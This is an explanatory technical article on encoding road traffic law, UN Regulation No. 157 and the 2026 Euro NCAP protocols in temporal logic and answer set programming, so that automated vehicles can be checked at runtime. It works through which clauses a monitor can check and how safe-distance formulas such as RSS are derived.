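# Encoding traffic rules and Euro NCAP requirements in temporal logic and answer set programming for runtime checking

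## What has to be translated, and into what

Traffic-rule formalisation means rewriting road law, vehicle regulations and safety-rating protocols as formulas or logic programs that a computer can evaluate. Engineers do this so that software can check an automated vehicle's behaviour against the rules, either on recorded drives or while the vehicle is moving. Much of the work uses temporal logic, a family of languages for describing how events may unfold over time. Other work uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming that suits rules with exceptions.

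Under §4(1) of the German road traffic code, the *Straßenverkehrsordnung* (StVO), a driver behind another vehicle "must, as a rule, keep a sufficient distance from that other vehicle", enough to pull up safely if it suddenly slows down or stops (English wording from Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*). The rule gives no number, so it does not directly settle whether 25 metres is sufficient for an ego vehicle (the vehicle under check) travelling at 50 km/h behind another car. That depends on how the two cars would move if the one in front braked, and so on how hard each can brake. Esterle and colleagues point out that the maximum deceleration has no clear definition and may change with the road surface. The phrase "as a rule" also allows exceptions without listing them, and an encoding has to define whether "behind" applies when a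 car is halfway through a lane change.

In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) note that engineers express a vehicle's behaviour as position, velocity and acceleration, while traffic rules rely on vague concepts. They therefore split the translation into two steps. Codification captures the rule's logical structure, such as "always, if the ego vehicle is moving behind another vehicle, then it keeps a safe distance". Concretisation replaces a vague term such as "safe distance" with a measurable condition. Without this second step, a computer cannot evaluate the formula. Careless concretisation is worse, because the program then gives definite answers about a condition that doesn't match the rule.

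### Three kinds of source text

Traffic law in many countries goes back to the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, which came into force in 1977. The treaty binds states, and Article 3 requires them to make their rules of the road conform in substance to its second chapter, though they may add rules and need not attach penalties. National codes such as the StVO bind drivers, whom the treaty defines as persons. Both the treaty and the StVO regulate following distance, but with slightly different aims, since the treaty requires enough room to avoid a collision and the StVO enough room to pull up safely. The treaty's distance rule is Article 13(3) in one unofficial copy and 13.5 in the citations of Esterle and colleagues, so anyone who encodes it should record which edition they used.

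Type approval is the legal procedure for permitting a vehicle model to be sold. For automated lane keeping systems, which control speed and steering within a lane for long periods without further input from the driver, the governing text is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties. The original version capped these systems at 60 km/h, and the 2023 version raised the limit to 130 km/h. Manufacturers must apply for approval, submit a representative vehicle and demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. Paragraph 5.1.2 requires the active system to comply with the traffic rules of the country in which it is driving, so manufacturers must show that their software follows laws written for human drivers. A related UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, acknowledges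 that full compliance might be out of reach for some manoeuvres because traffic rules are complex and vary between countries. It relies on the human driver's continued involvement to make up the difference.

Regulation No. 157 specifies following distance far more exactly than the treaty or the StVO, but only at low speed. Up to 60 km/h, the minimum gap is the vehicle's speed multiplied by a time gap from a table. At 50 km/h the time gap is 1.5 seconds for a passenger car, which gives 20.8 metres, and 2.2 seconds for a bus or a heavier goods vehicle, which gives 30.6 metres. The 25 metres in the example above would therefore be enough for a car but not for a bus. Above 60 km/h the regulation refers back to the minimum distances of the country of operation, so any vagueness in the national code carries over. The low-speed rules are also vague in places. After another vehicle cuts in, the system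 must restore the gap "at the next available opportunity" and without "harsh braking", but the regulation gives no number for either phrase. The text also changes over time. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a tracker of vehicle regulations, lists an adopted supplement that restricts regular lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. A team that encoded the lane-change conditions in 2023 would have to revise its encoding.

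Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, tests new models and awards them zero to five stars to inform buyers. Its rating protocol has no legal force, so manufacturers need to follow it only as far as they want the stars. Euro NCAP's members, manufacturers and third parties can all nominate a model, and its rules require whoever does so to accept the costs. Euro NCAP describes its testing as independent of regulation, with requirements that generally exceed the legal ones and become stricter every three years. According to SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, a car that merely meets the approval requirements gets no stars.

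Statutes and rating texts can treat the same function differently. Intelligent speed assistance, which informs the driver of the speed limit or helps to keep to it, has been mandatory on new vehicle types since 2022. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) reports that the voluntary rating now adds independent checks of speed-limit accuracy on real roads. The rating texts also use points and thresholds where a statute would state duties. Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has scored cars in four stages of 100 points each, with a minimum for each stage that helps determine the number of stars. This style has advantages for a programmer. For example, a program can directly calculate time to collision (TTC), which Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* protocol (2026), whose grades appear separately from the stars, defines as the time left before the test vehicle would strike the target if both kept their present speed.

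### Traces, predicates and temporal logic

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and outputs a verdict on a rule at each moment: satisfied, violated or still undecided. A trace is a time-ordered record of states, and each state holds the speeds, positions and signals at one moment. A predicate is a statement about a state that is either true or false, such as "the ego vehicle is in the left lane".

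Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) joins predicates with the familiar "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and adds operators that look along the trace:

- "always p" (written G p): p holds in this state and every later one;
- "eventually p" (F p): p holds in this state or some later one;
- "next p" (X p): p holds in the state that follows;
- "p until q" (p U q): q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that.

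A small example comes from Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, a review of the field. Whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the ego vehicle must slow down until she reaches the sidewalk:

G (on_road → (slowing U sidewalk))

Suppose, for simplicity, that a whole drive is a trace of five states. A pedestrian steps off the kerb in the second state and has crossed the road by the fourth.

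| State | on_road | slowing | sidewalk | slowing U sidewalk | on_road → (slowing U sidewalk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | false | false | true | true | true |
| 5 | false | false | true | true | true |

The "until" column is easiest to fill in from the bottom. "Slowing until sidewalk" is true in a state if the pedestrian is on the sidewalk in that state, or if the car is slowing and the same formula is true in the next state. It is true in states 5 and 4 because she is on the sidewalk. It is true in state 3 because the car is slowing and the formula is true in state 4, and state 2 follows from state 3 in the same way. It is true in state 1 because she has not yet left the sidewalk. The last column is an implication, which is false only where its premise is true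 and its conclusion is false. No state in this trace meets that condition, so the column is true throughout, as "always" requires, and the trace satisfies the rule.

If the driver releases the brake in state 3, the car is no longer slowing while the pedestrian is still on the road, so "slowing until sidewalk" is false in state 3. It is also false in state 2, where its value depends on state 3. The rule is broken, and a monitor can report this as soon as it reads state 3, because nothing in states 4 and 5 could undo the violation.

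Mehdipour and colleagues note that LTL formulas strictly apply to infinite executions, whereas a monitor has only ever seen a finite part of a drive. That part can show that an "always" rule has been broken, but not that the rule will hold for the rest of the drive. A plain "eventually" rule, such as "the ego vehicle eventually stops", can be confirmed but never refuted, because the car might still stop later. Adding a deadline makes such a rule refutable. Metric Temporal Logic (MTL) puts time bounds on the operators, so that "slowing U[0,5] stopped" requires the ego vehicle to slow down until it stops, and to stop within 5 seconds. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) applies time-bounded operators to real-valued signals and can also measure by how much a rule is satisfied or violated, which is called its robustness. Under a 50 km/h limit, a drive that peaks at 47 km/h has a robustness of +3, and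 one that peaks at 53 km/h has a robustness of −3.

In the technical sense used in this literature, a safety specification is any formula requiring that something unwanted never happen, even if it is harmless. As Mehdipour and colleagues observe, "stay in lane at all times" is a safety specification, although changing lanes is often acceptable.

### Answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) starts from facts and if-then rules. A rule has a conclusion on the left, the sign ":-", which reads as "if", and conditions on the right:

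```
at_light.
must_stop :- at_light, not green.
```

This program contains the fact that the ego vehicle is at a traffic light, and a rule that it must stop if it is at a light and the light is not green. The word "not" means negation as failure, so "not green" holds when the program cannot derive "green". With no fact about the colour, the program concludes "must_stop". If the camera supplies the fact "green", the rule no longer applies and the conclusion disappears. An extra premise never removes a conclusion in classical logic, but it often does in legal rules. For example, the duty to keep right in the StVO lapses when dense traffic justifies it, and an ASP rule can express that by including "not dense_traffic" among its conditions.

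The convention has a trap in it. Suppose that a programmer writes the traffic-light rule from the other side:

```
may_enter :- at_light, not red.
```

This version behaves differently from the earlier rule when data are missing, although the two look nearly equivalent to a human reader. If a lorry blocks the camera's view of the light, the program has no fact about red, so "not red" holds and the program derives that the car may enter the junction. Under the earlier rule, the car had to stop in the same situation. The result depends on which predicate follows the "not". ASP also offers a stronger negation, which requires positive evidence that the light is not red, and a careful encoding would use it here.

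A solver takes the rules and facts and returns answer sets, the consistent sets of conclusions that the program supports. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz defined these exactly in 1988, under the name "stable models". To test a candidate set, one deletes every rule containing "not p" for some p in the set, then erases the remaining "not" conditions. The candidate is an answer set if it contains exactly what follows from the reduced program. For the two-line program above, {at_light, must_stop} is an answer set. It does not contain "green", so the rule shrinks to "must_stop if at_light", and the reduced program yields exactly those two atoms. The smaller set {at_light} fails because the same reduced program also yields "must_stop". Some programs have several answer sets. The rules "go if not wait" and "wait if not go" have two, one containing "go" and the other "wait". Other programs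 have none, which can be a sign that the rules contradict each other. Realistic rules also contain variables, for "any vehicle" or "any lane", which the system replaces with actual vehicles and lanes before solving, a step called grounding.

### Why check during the drive

Engineers can check a formula before the car is on the road as well as while it is driving. Formal verification tries to prove that every possible behaviour of a system satisfies the formula. A successful proof covers situations that nobody thought to test, but it applies only to the model. If the model assumes dry asphalt, the proof does not cover ice. Simulation runs the driving software through a set of scenarios and evaluates the formula on each resulting trace, which gives direct evidence about those scenarios and only indirect evidence about others. Runtime checking evaluates the formula on the trace that the car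 is producing now. It guarantees nothing about the next drive, but it covers the car's current situation, even if neither the model nor the test set anticipated it.

Type approval relies on evidence gathered before a vehicle is sold. Under Regulation No. 157, a technical service inspects the manufacturer's safety approach and tests the system on a track and on public roads. A runtime monitor can keep checking the system after the sale, including in weather and countries that the tests didn't cover.

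Runtime checking is especially attractive for learned components, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians or chooses manoeuvres. Nobody can tell from a network's weights whether it follows the distance rule, and retraining may change the car's behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that exact verification of neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical reasoning, is NP-hard. This means roughly that no known method handles every case in reasonable time as the systems grow. The result describes the worst case, and some approximate methods give up completeness in order to scale. A monitor avoids the problem because it needs only the trace, regardless of how the controller reached its decision. It still depends on perception, because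 if the network misses the pedestrian, "on_road" is false in the trace and the monitor reports no violation.

Proof and monitoring can also work together. Rizaldi and colleagues verified their concretised predicates in the theorem prover Isabelle and generated monitoring code from the result. They proved the translation behind the monitor correct, but not the car itself, so the car still needed monitoring.

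### From program logic to road rules

In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic to reason about computer programs. MTL followed in 1990 and STL in 2004. Work on formalising road rules came later. Esterle and colleagues credit Vanholme and colleagues with the first detailed analysis of the Vienna Convention's rules for highway driving. That analysis used numerical inequalities and did not concretely formalise most behavioural rules, including those for overtaking. Reyes Castro and colleagues wrote rules in LTL for a motion planner, but their examples, such as not crossing a solid centre line, depended only on the ego vehicle. In 2015 Rizaldi and Althoff formalised parts of the convention in higher-order logic, the richer language that Isabelle uses, and the verified monitor followed in 2017. That year Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model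 that defines safe distance and right of way between the ego vehicle and one other road user at a time.

By 2020 researchers were publishing sets of rules for a whole type of road. Esterle and colleagues covered dual carriageways in LTL, and Maierhofer and colleagues covered interstates in MTL, drawing on court decisions as well as statutes. Some researchers wanted a planner that obeys the law, others wanted contracts between vehicles that guarantee safety, and others wanted to establish liability from recorded traces. These different purposes are probably one reason the literature contains several incompatible formulas for the same safe distance.

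The steps come in much the same order whatever the purpose. Engineers choose the clauses that a car can check from its own sensors and maps, replace vague terms with measurable conditions, and write the result in temporal logic or ASP. They then settle exceptions and conflicts between rules, and check the translation against the original text. This check matters more when a language model has drafted the translation. The resulting monitor can then run on a moving car, and engineers can use its verdicts to correct or overrule a machine-learned driver.

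## Choosing the clauses that can be checked while driving

Most sentences in a rating protocol cannot become rules for a runtime monitor. Many describe the test track or how the score is calculated, and others list the documents a manufacturer must submit. An engineer who wants to monitor a car against Euro NCAP therefore has to pick out the clauses that can be checked while driving before writing any formulas.

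### The Euro NCAP scheme since January 2026

The current Euro NCAP scheme has four stages. Safe Driving covers technology that supports the driver on an ordinary journey, Crash Avoidance covers warnings and automatic interventions in dangerous situations, Crash Protection covers injuries in a collision, and Post-Crash Safety covers the rescue afterwards. The July version of Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides the points in each stage among several elements. The thresholds for five stars start lower in Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance than in the other two stages.

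| Stage | Elements and points | Minimum for five stars in 2026 / 2027 / later |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | occupant monitoring 30, driver engagement 30, vehicle assistance 40 | 60% / 70% / 80% |
| Crash Avoidance | frontal collisions 60, lane departure collisions 20, low-speed collisions 20 | 70% / 80% / 80% |
| Crash Protection | frontal impact 40, side impact 35, rear impact 5, impacts with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users 20 | 80% / 80% / 80% |
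| Post-Crash Safety | rescue information 40, post-crash intervention 25, extrication 35 | 80% / 80% / 80% |

The weakest stage limits the number of stars, with some leeway. Among the first three stages, up to 5 surplus points from one stage can make up a shortfall in a neighbouring one, so a car with 66% in Crash Avoidance could still reach five stars in 2026 if it had points to spare in Safe Driving. Other caps apply regardless of surplus points. For example, a car gets at most four stars if its crash tests leave any body region rated red.

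Very little in the last two stages concerns how a car behaves in traffic, so the candidates for runtime checking come from Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance.

### Sorting the clauses on vehicle assistance

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), version 1.2, covers the 40 vehicle-assistance points in Safe Driving: 20 for speed assistance, 15 for adaptive cruise control (which holds a set speed and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead) and 5 for steering assistance. Very different kinds of clauses often appear on the same page.

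The clauses that best suit a monitor describe behaviour over time. After a change in the speed limit, the speed control function should adopt a new set speed, or offer it to the driver, within 5 seconds. If the new set speed is below the car's current speed, the function "shall start reducing the vehicle speed", or start a warning no later than 30 seconds after the speed is set. A recording of less than a minute is enough to check either clause, and both translate readily into temporal logic with time bounds.

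Even these clauses leave some decisions to the engineer. The first uses "should" and the second "shall", so only the second is clearly a firm requirement. The 30-second limit in the second clause could apply either to both options or only to the warning. If it applies only to the warning, slowing down has no deadline, and no finite trace could show that the car had failed to do it.

A third clause requires an acoustic warning when the speed control function cannot hold the set speed and the car exceeds it. No warning is required when the driver has deliberately pressed the accelerator harder, or for systems that brake actively to hold the speed. The first exception can start and end within seconds, so a monitor needs the pedal signal to check it. The second depends on the car's design, so an engineer can settle it once for each model.

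Other clauses describe the interface. The speed-limit display must be "default-ON", which means that it is on at the start of every journey and that the driver cannot switch it off with a single momentary push of a button. One state at the start of the journey is enough to check the first requirement. A trace provides evidence about the second only if somebody pushes the button, and it violates the clause if one short push turns the display off. Testing the button once in a workshop would be much simpler.

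Clauses on test set-up apply to the laboratory. For example, in the cruise-control tests the driver selects the closest following distance, and the system must be active before the car is within 10 seconds or 250 metres of the target, whichever is lower. Scoring clauses apply only to the person calculating the score. An intelligent speed limiter earns 5 points and an intelligent cruise control earns 8, and a less accurate speedometer halves either score.

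Some clauses require a dossier of evidence that a single car cannot produce on a single journey. For example, some speed limits apply only in rain or at certain times of day, and a manufacturer that wants points for displaying them must show that the system gives the right information during at least 80% of typical driving. The evidence has to cover ten named countries and at least half of the countries in which Euro NCAP's ratings apply, and it includes road evaluations of about 400 km. Clauses about documents have even less to do with what a trace records. Under Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), a system earns 10 points if its name contains a form of the word "assist", and a name containing "auto" or "pilot" earns none.

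The vehicle-assistance protocol uses the abbreviation SCF for two different functions. On one page it means a system that actively limits or controls the car's speed, and on the next it means one that lets drivers set a speed above which they want to be warned. An engineer who uses the second definition will apply the 30-second clause to the wrong component.

### Why a percentage has no breaking point

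The speed-limit accuracy requirement looks like a good candidate for monitoring, because it has a number in it and concerns driving on real roads. Euro NCAP scores it with two measures worth 2 points each. The first is a share of distance:

accuracy by distance = (km with the correct limit displayed) / (total km driven)

This must exceed 80%. The laboratory measures it on a public-road route of at least 2,000 km through three to five countries, with at least 20% of the distance in each country and at least 10% of the total at night.

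On a 2,000 km route, if the display has so far been right for c km and wrong for w km, its final share of correct distance will be between c/2,000 and (2,000 − w)/2,000. The car has failed once w reaches 400 and passed once c exceeds 1,600. Until then, the only correct verdict is "undecided". The earliest possible failure is after 400 km, and only if the display has been wrong the whole way. A five-minute trace at 130 km/h covers about 11 km, so it cannot violate the requirement even if the display is wrong throughout.

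The problem is worse off the test route, because an owner's driving has no fixed total distance. Later driving could always reverse the result so far, so a monitor would report "undecided" for as long as the car was in use. One could strengthen the rule to "the displayed limit is always correct", which a single wrong metre would violate. But that is a different requirement, because a car that is wrong for 15% of the distance would pass the original rule and fail the new one.

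The figure also depends on the mix of roads. In each country, at least 60% of the route is highway and at most 10% is urban. A car could therefore show the wrong limit on every urban kilometre and still score 90%, so its pass would be poor evidence of how it performs in towns. The second measure probably reduces this problem, because it counts events such as a change in the limit, and limits tend to change more often in towns. But it counts only the kinds of speed limit that the manufacturer claims to handle, whereas the distance measure counts all of them. The event threshold is printed as "> 80 -10%", which presumably means 80% with an allowance of ten points.

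The event measure includes a rule that a short trace can violate. Above 20 km/h, the display must change within 2 seconds before or after the legal limit changes. At lower speeds, a change within 10 metres also counts. (Both numbers are in square brackets, which usually mark a provisional value.) The rule is difficult to check while driving because the monitor needs to know the legal limit. The laboratory annotates the limit, and the published thresholds assume that the annotation is perfect. A car on the road has only its own estimate, which is what it displays, and comparing the display with itself will never reveal an error. A monitor would need a second source, such as an independent map, and even then it could report only that the two disagree.

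### From a track test to a duty on the road

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) contains clauses that look much more like rules of the road. In its simplest scenario, the car drives towards the back of a stationary vehicle, at test speeds from 10 to 80 km/h in steps of 10. Tests up to 50 km/h assess automatic emergency braking. Tests from 60 km/h assess the collision warning, unless the manufacturer chooses to show that automatic braking alone is enough. In a warning test, a robot brakes in place of the driver 1.2 seconds after the warning, at about 4 m/s².

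Each run begins at a TTC of 4 seconds, which is about 56 metres from the target at 50 km/h. From then until the system intervenes, the car may exceed the test speed by no more than 1 km/h and stray no more than 5 cm from its line. The track is dry and almost level, with a peak braking coefficient (a measure of grip) of at least 0.9. The air temperature is between 5 and 40 °C, the wind is below 10 m/s, and visibility exceeds 1 km. No other object that could disturb the sensors may stand near the path.

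The score depends on the relative speed at impact. The protocol gives the bands for a 60 km/h run at a stationary motorcycle, for which it uses the same scale:

| Speed at impact | Colour | Sub-score |
|---|---|---|
| no impact | green | 1.00 |
| up to 10 km/h | yellow | 0.75 |
| over 10, up to 20 km/h | orange | 0.50 |
| over 20, up to 30 km/h | brown | 0.25 |
| over 30 km/h | red | 0 |

The manufacturer predicts a colour for every combination of speed and impact position, and the laboratory checks a few at random, with a tolerance of 2 km/h on the impact speed. For the stationary-car scenario, it draws three combinations from the standard range and two from the extended range. If the manufacturer provides no evidence for its standard-range predictions, it keeps 67% of the score for that range when two of the three checks confirm them, and none of it when only one does. The whole scenario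 is worth 1.5 of the 100 points for Crash Avoidance.

An engineer might turn this test into a rule for the open road that requires the ego vehicle to stop without touching any stationary vehicle in its path. On the test track at 50 km/h, stopping takes at best about 11 metres of braking, and 56 metres are available. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, it takes about 98 metres, so a car that met the obstacle at the same distance and speed would break the rule however well its brakes worked. The stationary vehicle may also come into view much later than on the track, for instance when a van in front swerves around it.

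It is better to leave out the test scene and keep the quantities that the test measures, such as TTC and closing speed, in a rule that takes the available grip into account. Without the test conditions, the original rule demands the impossible. Writing them into the premise would limit the rule to a dry, level road in good light with nothing else nearby. The premise would then be false whenever it rained, so the monitor would report no violations in the weather when people would most want it to work.

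Euro NCAP has tried to make the scene less artificial. It awards some points for "robustness layers", variations on the basic test. For example, the laboratory may turn the target by up to 20 degrees or hand the steering over from a robot to a human driver 4 seconds before impact. For rain, fog and low sun, manufacturers submit data from real-world driving, and the laboratory runs no verification test. The laboratory also leaves head-on collisions out of its regular programme because of the limits of the target platforms and the risk of damage or injury. Evidence for head-on collisions comes from simulation or the manufacturer's own track.

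Test results can vary even within the permitted tolerances. In *Simulations on Consumer Tests*, Berger, Block and colleagues (2015) simulated the stationary-car test at 25 km/h with an emergency braking system treated as a black box. The protocol of the time allowed the same 1 km/h of excess speed and 10 cm of sideways deviation. They drove the virtual car at 25.0, 25.4 and 25.8 km/h, either straight along the ideal line or weaving by up to 10 cm, and calculated the impact speed from the moment the system triggered. On the ideal line, the impact speeds were 0, 5.4 and 6.35 km/h. With weaving, the impact speed rose from 0 to 4.8 km/h in the 25.0 km/h test but fell from 5.4 to 1.81 km/h in the 25.4 km/h test. In a second experiment, the car sped up slightly just before the trigger point and avoided every collision on the ideal line.

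All these runs counted as valid tests of the same system. Berger and colleagues, several of whom worked at Volkswagen, described the reversed pattern as an anomaly to discuss with the supplier and said the results needed to be confirmed on a proving ground. They studied one algorithm at one speed, and assumed a constant deceleration of 3.5 m/s² after a short delay instead of simulating the brakes in detail. Still, the spread is a reason not to treat one track result as a fact about the car, because a difference of half a km/h or a few centimetres may change whether "the ego vehicle avoids the collision" is true.

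Losing a point is also not the same as committing an offence. A car that hits the test target at 8 km/h keeps three quarters of its sub-score, but on a public road it would have had a collision. Conversely, a car can earn points for behaviour that would break a traffic rule. Under the vehicle-assistance protocol, cruise control earns 0.2 points if it recognises a stop sign and slows to 30 km/h or less when the driver does not respond. Euro NCAP is rating help for a driver who remains responsible for stopping. If an engineer used that threshold as the stop-sign rule for an automated car, the monitor would not flag the car for driving past the sign at 30 km/h. ETSC welcomes the new protocols but maintains that voluntary ratings are no substitute for legislation.

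### Clauses that state duties

UN Regulation No. 157 and traffic law are easier to monitor in this respect, because their requirements apply to a vehicle or driver on any road. The regulation's minimum gap, for example, applies whenever the lane keeping system is following another vehicle at up to 60 km/h. The monitor can check this without a staged scene, using only the speed and the gap. A single state in which the gap is too short indicates a possible violation, unless another vehicle has just cut in. National traffic codes are vaguer, but they also apply throughout the drive.

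On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), which links the text as document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139. These systems perform the whole driving task, including steering, braking and signalling. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must demonstrate "compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track testing, and real‑world trials". They must also monitor and report performance after deployment, and equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data.

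That list of methods does not include formal logic, but simulated drives have to be checked for traffic rule violations, and an encoded rule can check thousands of them. The recorded data could also supply traces if they contain the signals the rules need.

WAM expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month, but an AI-generated summary on the page for The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date seems more plausible because the same forum adopted Regulation No. 157 in June 2020 and it took effect the following January. The session also approved a parallel global technical regulation. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed it jointly. China is now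 drafting mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which can call on a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human within their operating area. Anyone encoding rules for several markets will have to treat these texts separately.

Published formalisations have mostly covered law. The rule sets of Rizaldi, Esterle and Maierhofer and their colleagues all start from traffic codes or the Vienna Convention, and UN regulations are suited to the same approach because they state explicit conditions and numbers. Work on Euro NCAP has mostly made the test scenes machine-readable and left the requirements in prose. Berger and colleagues represented the permitted variations as a graph and wrote a small language for describing scenarios, but did not use temporal logic or ASP. Euro NCAP refers laboratories and manufacturers to public scenario files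 for one of its head-on tests. Such files specify where each vehicle starts and how it moves, but an engineer still has to write the rule for judging the result. Temporal-logic or ASP versions of the 2026 protocols are rare, if they exist at all, so anyone who encodes these clauses has little earlier work to check against.

### What to keep and what to drop

| Kind of clause | Example | What would settle it | Use in a runtime monitor |
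|---|---|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory duty | minimum gap under Regulation No. 157 | one state, or a few seconds after a cut-in | encode |
| Behaviour over time | slow down or warn within 30 seconds of a lower set speed | less than a minute of driving | encode, after settling the ambiguity |
| Interface property | speed-limit display on at the start of a journey | one state | encode; test the push-button condition in a workshop |
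| Test set-up and tolerance | dry track, speed within 1 km/h | the laboratory's records | drop |
| Score | 0.75 for an impact at up to 10 km/h | arithmetic after the test | drop the points, keep the measured quantity |
| Dossier or document | evidence on rain-dependent limits, name of the system | an assessor reading a file | drop |
| Statistic | correct limit over more than 80% of the distance | most of a fixed route | drop as a verdict; a counter can still log it |

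A workable rule is to keep a clause only if someone can describe, in signals the car has, a short stretch of ordinary driving that would break it. The 30-second clause passes because it is broken when the set speed drops below the current speed and, half a minute later, the car has neither begun to slow down nor given a warning. The 80% requirement fails because no short stretch can break it. The 2-second display rule passes only on cars that have an independent speed limit, which most present cars lack. For a clause taken from a track test, the car must also have been able to do better in the stretch described. Hitting a stationary vehicle on sheet ice does not qualify by itself, but approaching it too fast for the ice might.

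## Turning vague words into measurable conditions

Even if a short stretch of driving is enough to break a clause, the clause may contain words that no sensor measures. Examples are "sufficient" distance in the StVO and "endangered", "obstructed" and "as soon as possible" in the German overtaking rule. To turn such words into measurable conditions, an engineer has to decide what to measure and where to set the limit. Sources for these decisions can range from court rulings to tyre tests.

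### Where the limits come from

§5(4) of the StVO forbids drivers who move left to overtake from endangering road users behind them. Rizaldi and colleagues consulted court rulings and legal commentaries to interpret this rule. German rulings published in 1954 and 1992 allow a driver to pull out even if the car behind has to slow down, as long as it can do so safely and without a collision. Since "endangered" therefore means more than "inconvenienced", the team replaced the ban on endangering with a requirement to keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind. The commentaries give no number for that distance, but they rely on the same sudden-braking test as §4(1), so it can be calculated from the physics of braking.

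The same rule tells the overtaking driver to return to the right lane as soon as possible. Rizaldi and colleagues required the car to start merging exactly when the gap to the overtaken vehicle is safe. They tested this on a simulated manoeuvre from an existing controller, which failed because at some moments the gap was safe but the car was not starting to merge. They then weakened the condition so that the car may merge only when the gap is safe, and the manoeuvre passed. But a car that stayed in the left lane forever would also pass, so the weaker condition no longer enforces the duty to return. A time limit would restore the duty, but someone would also have to justify its length.

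Braking rates can come from physics or from rules of thumb. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff) takes them from crash reconstruction, whose friction values lawyers also use in court. For a car on a dry road, a friction coefficient of 0.8 gives a maximum deceleration of 7.84 m/s². *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) sets one of its braking rates so that its formula roughly matches the German rule *halber Tacho* ("half the speedometer"), which recommends a gap in metres of half the speed in km/h.

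Researchers can also use recorded driving to test a limit. The checker by Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff classified 99.74% of about 3.9 million data points from US Highway 101 as safe, but they assumed that the ego vehicle reacts instantly. Under that assumption, two cars with equal speeds and equal brakes stop in the same distance, so any gap above zero counts as safe. The high percentage probably results more from this assumption than from careful driving.

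Engineers need to document these choices so that readers can tell a court's view from a programmer's guess. Rizaldi and colleagues list the intended meaning of each predicate and cite the commentaries paragraph by paragraph. Reimann and colleagues report that they chose values similar to those in two earlier formalisations, and give a reason only for the braking rate that they matched to the rule of thumb. A useful record would give the clause and its edition, the condition that replaces the vague word, the source of each number and any assumed circumstances, such as a dry road. It would also explain the predicate names. In Reimann and colleagues' formulas, aheadOf(a, b) is true when b is ahead of a, so anyone who relied on the name alone would swap the two vehicles.

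### Deriving a safe distance

Suppose that the ego vehicle is driving at speed v_e behind another vehicle with speed v_o. The vehicle in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, with deceleration b_o. The ego vehicle keeps its speed for a reaction time δ and then brakes with deceleration b_e. (Rizaldi and colleagues write decelerations as negative numbers; here they are positive.)

A vehicle that brakes from speed v with constant deceleration b stops after v²/(2b) metres. Including the reaction time, the ego vehicle therefore travels v_e·δ + v_e²/(2b_e), while the vehicle in front travels v_o²/(2b_o). The ego vehicle stops behind the other if the initial gap is larger than the difference:

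d = v_e·δ + v_e²/(2b_e) − v_o²/(2b_o)

In their worked example, Rizaldi and colleagues use a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 8 m/s² for every vehicle. If both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, each needs 48.2 metres to brake to a stop. The braking distances cancel, leaving the 27.8 metres the ego vehicle covers before it reacts.

Comparing the stopping positions is not always enough. Suppose the vehicle in front is a lorry that can brake at only 5 m/s². From 100 km/h it travels 77.2 metres before it stops, whereas the ego vehicle travels 76.0 metres, including the reaction time. The formula gives −1.2 metres, which implies that the ego vehicle needs no gap. But after one second the lorry is 5 m/s slower and the gap has shrunk by 2.5 metres. Although the ego vehicle now brakes harder than the lorry, it closes in by another 4.2 metres before their speeds match. It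 therefore needs a gap of 6.7 metres to avoid hitting the lorry while both are still moving.

Rizaldi and colleagues distinguish five cases by where the ego vehicle would stop and use a separate formula for collisions during braking. They proved in Isabelle that the resulting checker accepts a gap exactly when the two vehicles, moving as assumed, never touch. The proof does not show that 8 m/s² is the right braking rate.

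### The RSS distance and its encoding

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) makes a further pessimistic assumption, that the rear car may be accelerating when the front car starts to brake. Its minimum distance is:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. After responding, the rear car brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. If a is zero, the formula reduces to the simple one above. Reimann and colleagues describe b_min as a comfortable braking rate, so it may be well below the hardest braking the car is capable of.

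RSS also defines a minimum lateral distance, which leaves a small clearance between two cars even if they move sideways towards each other during the response time and then correct. A situation is dangerous only if both the lateral and the longitudinal distances are too short.

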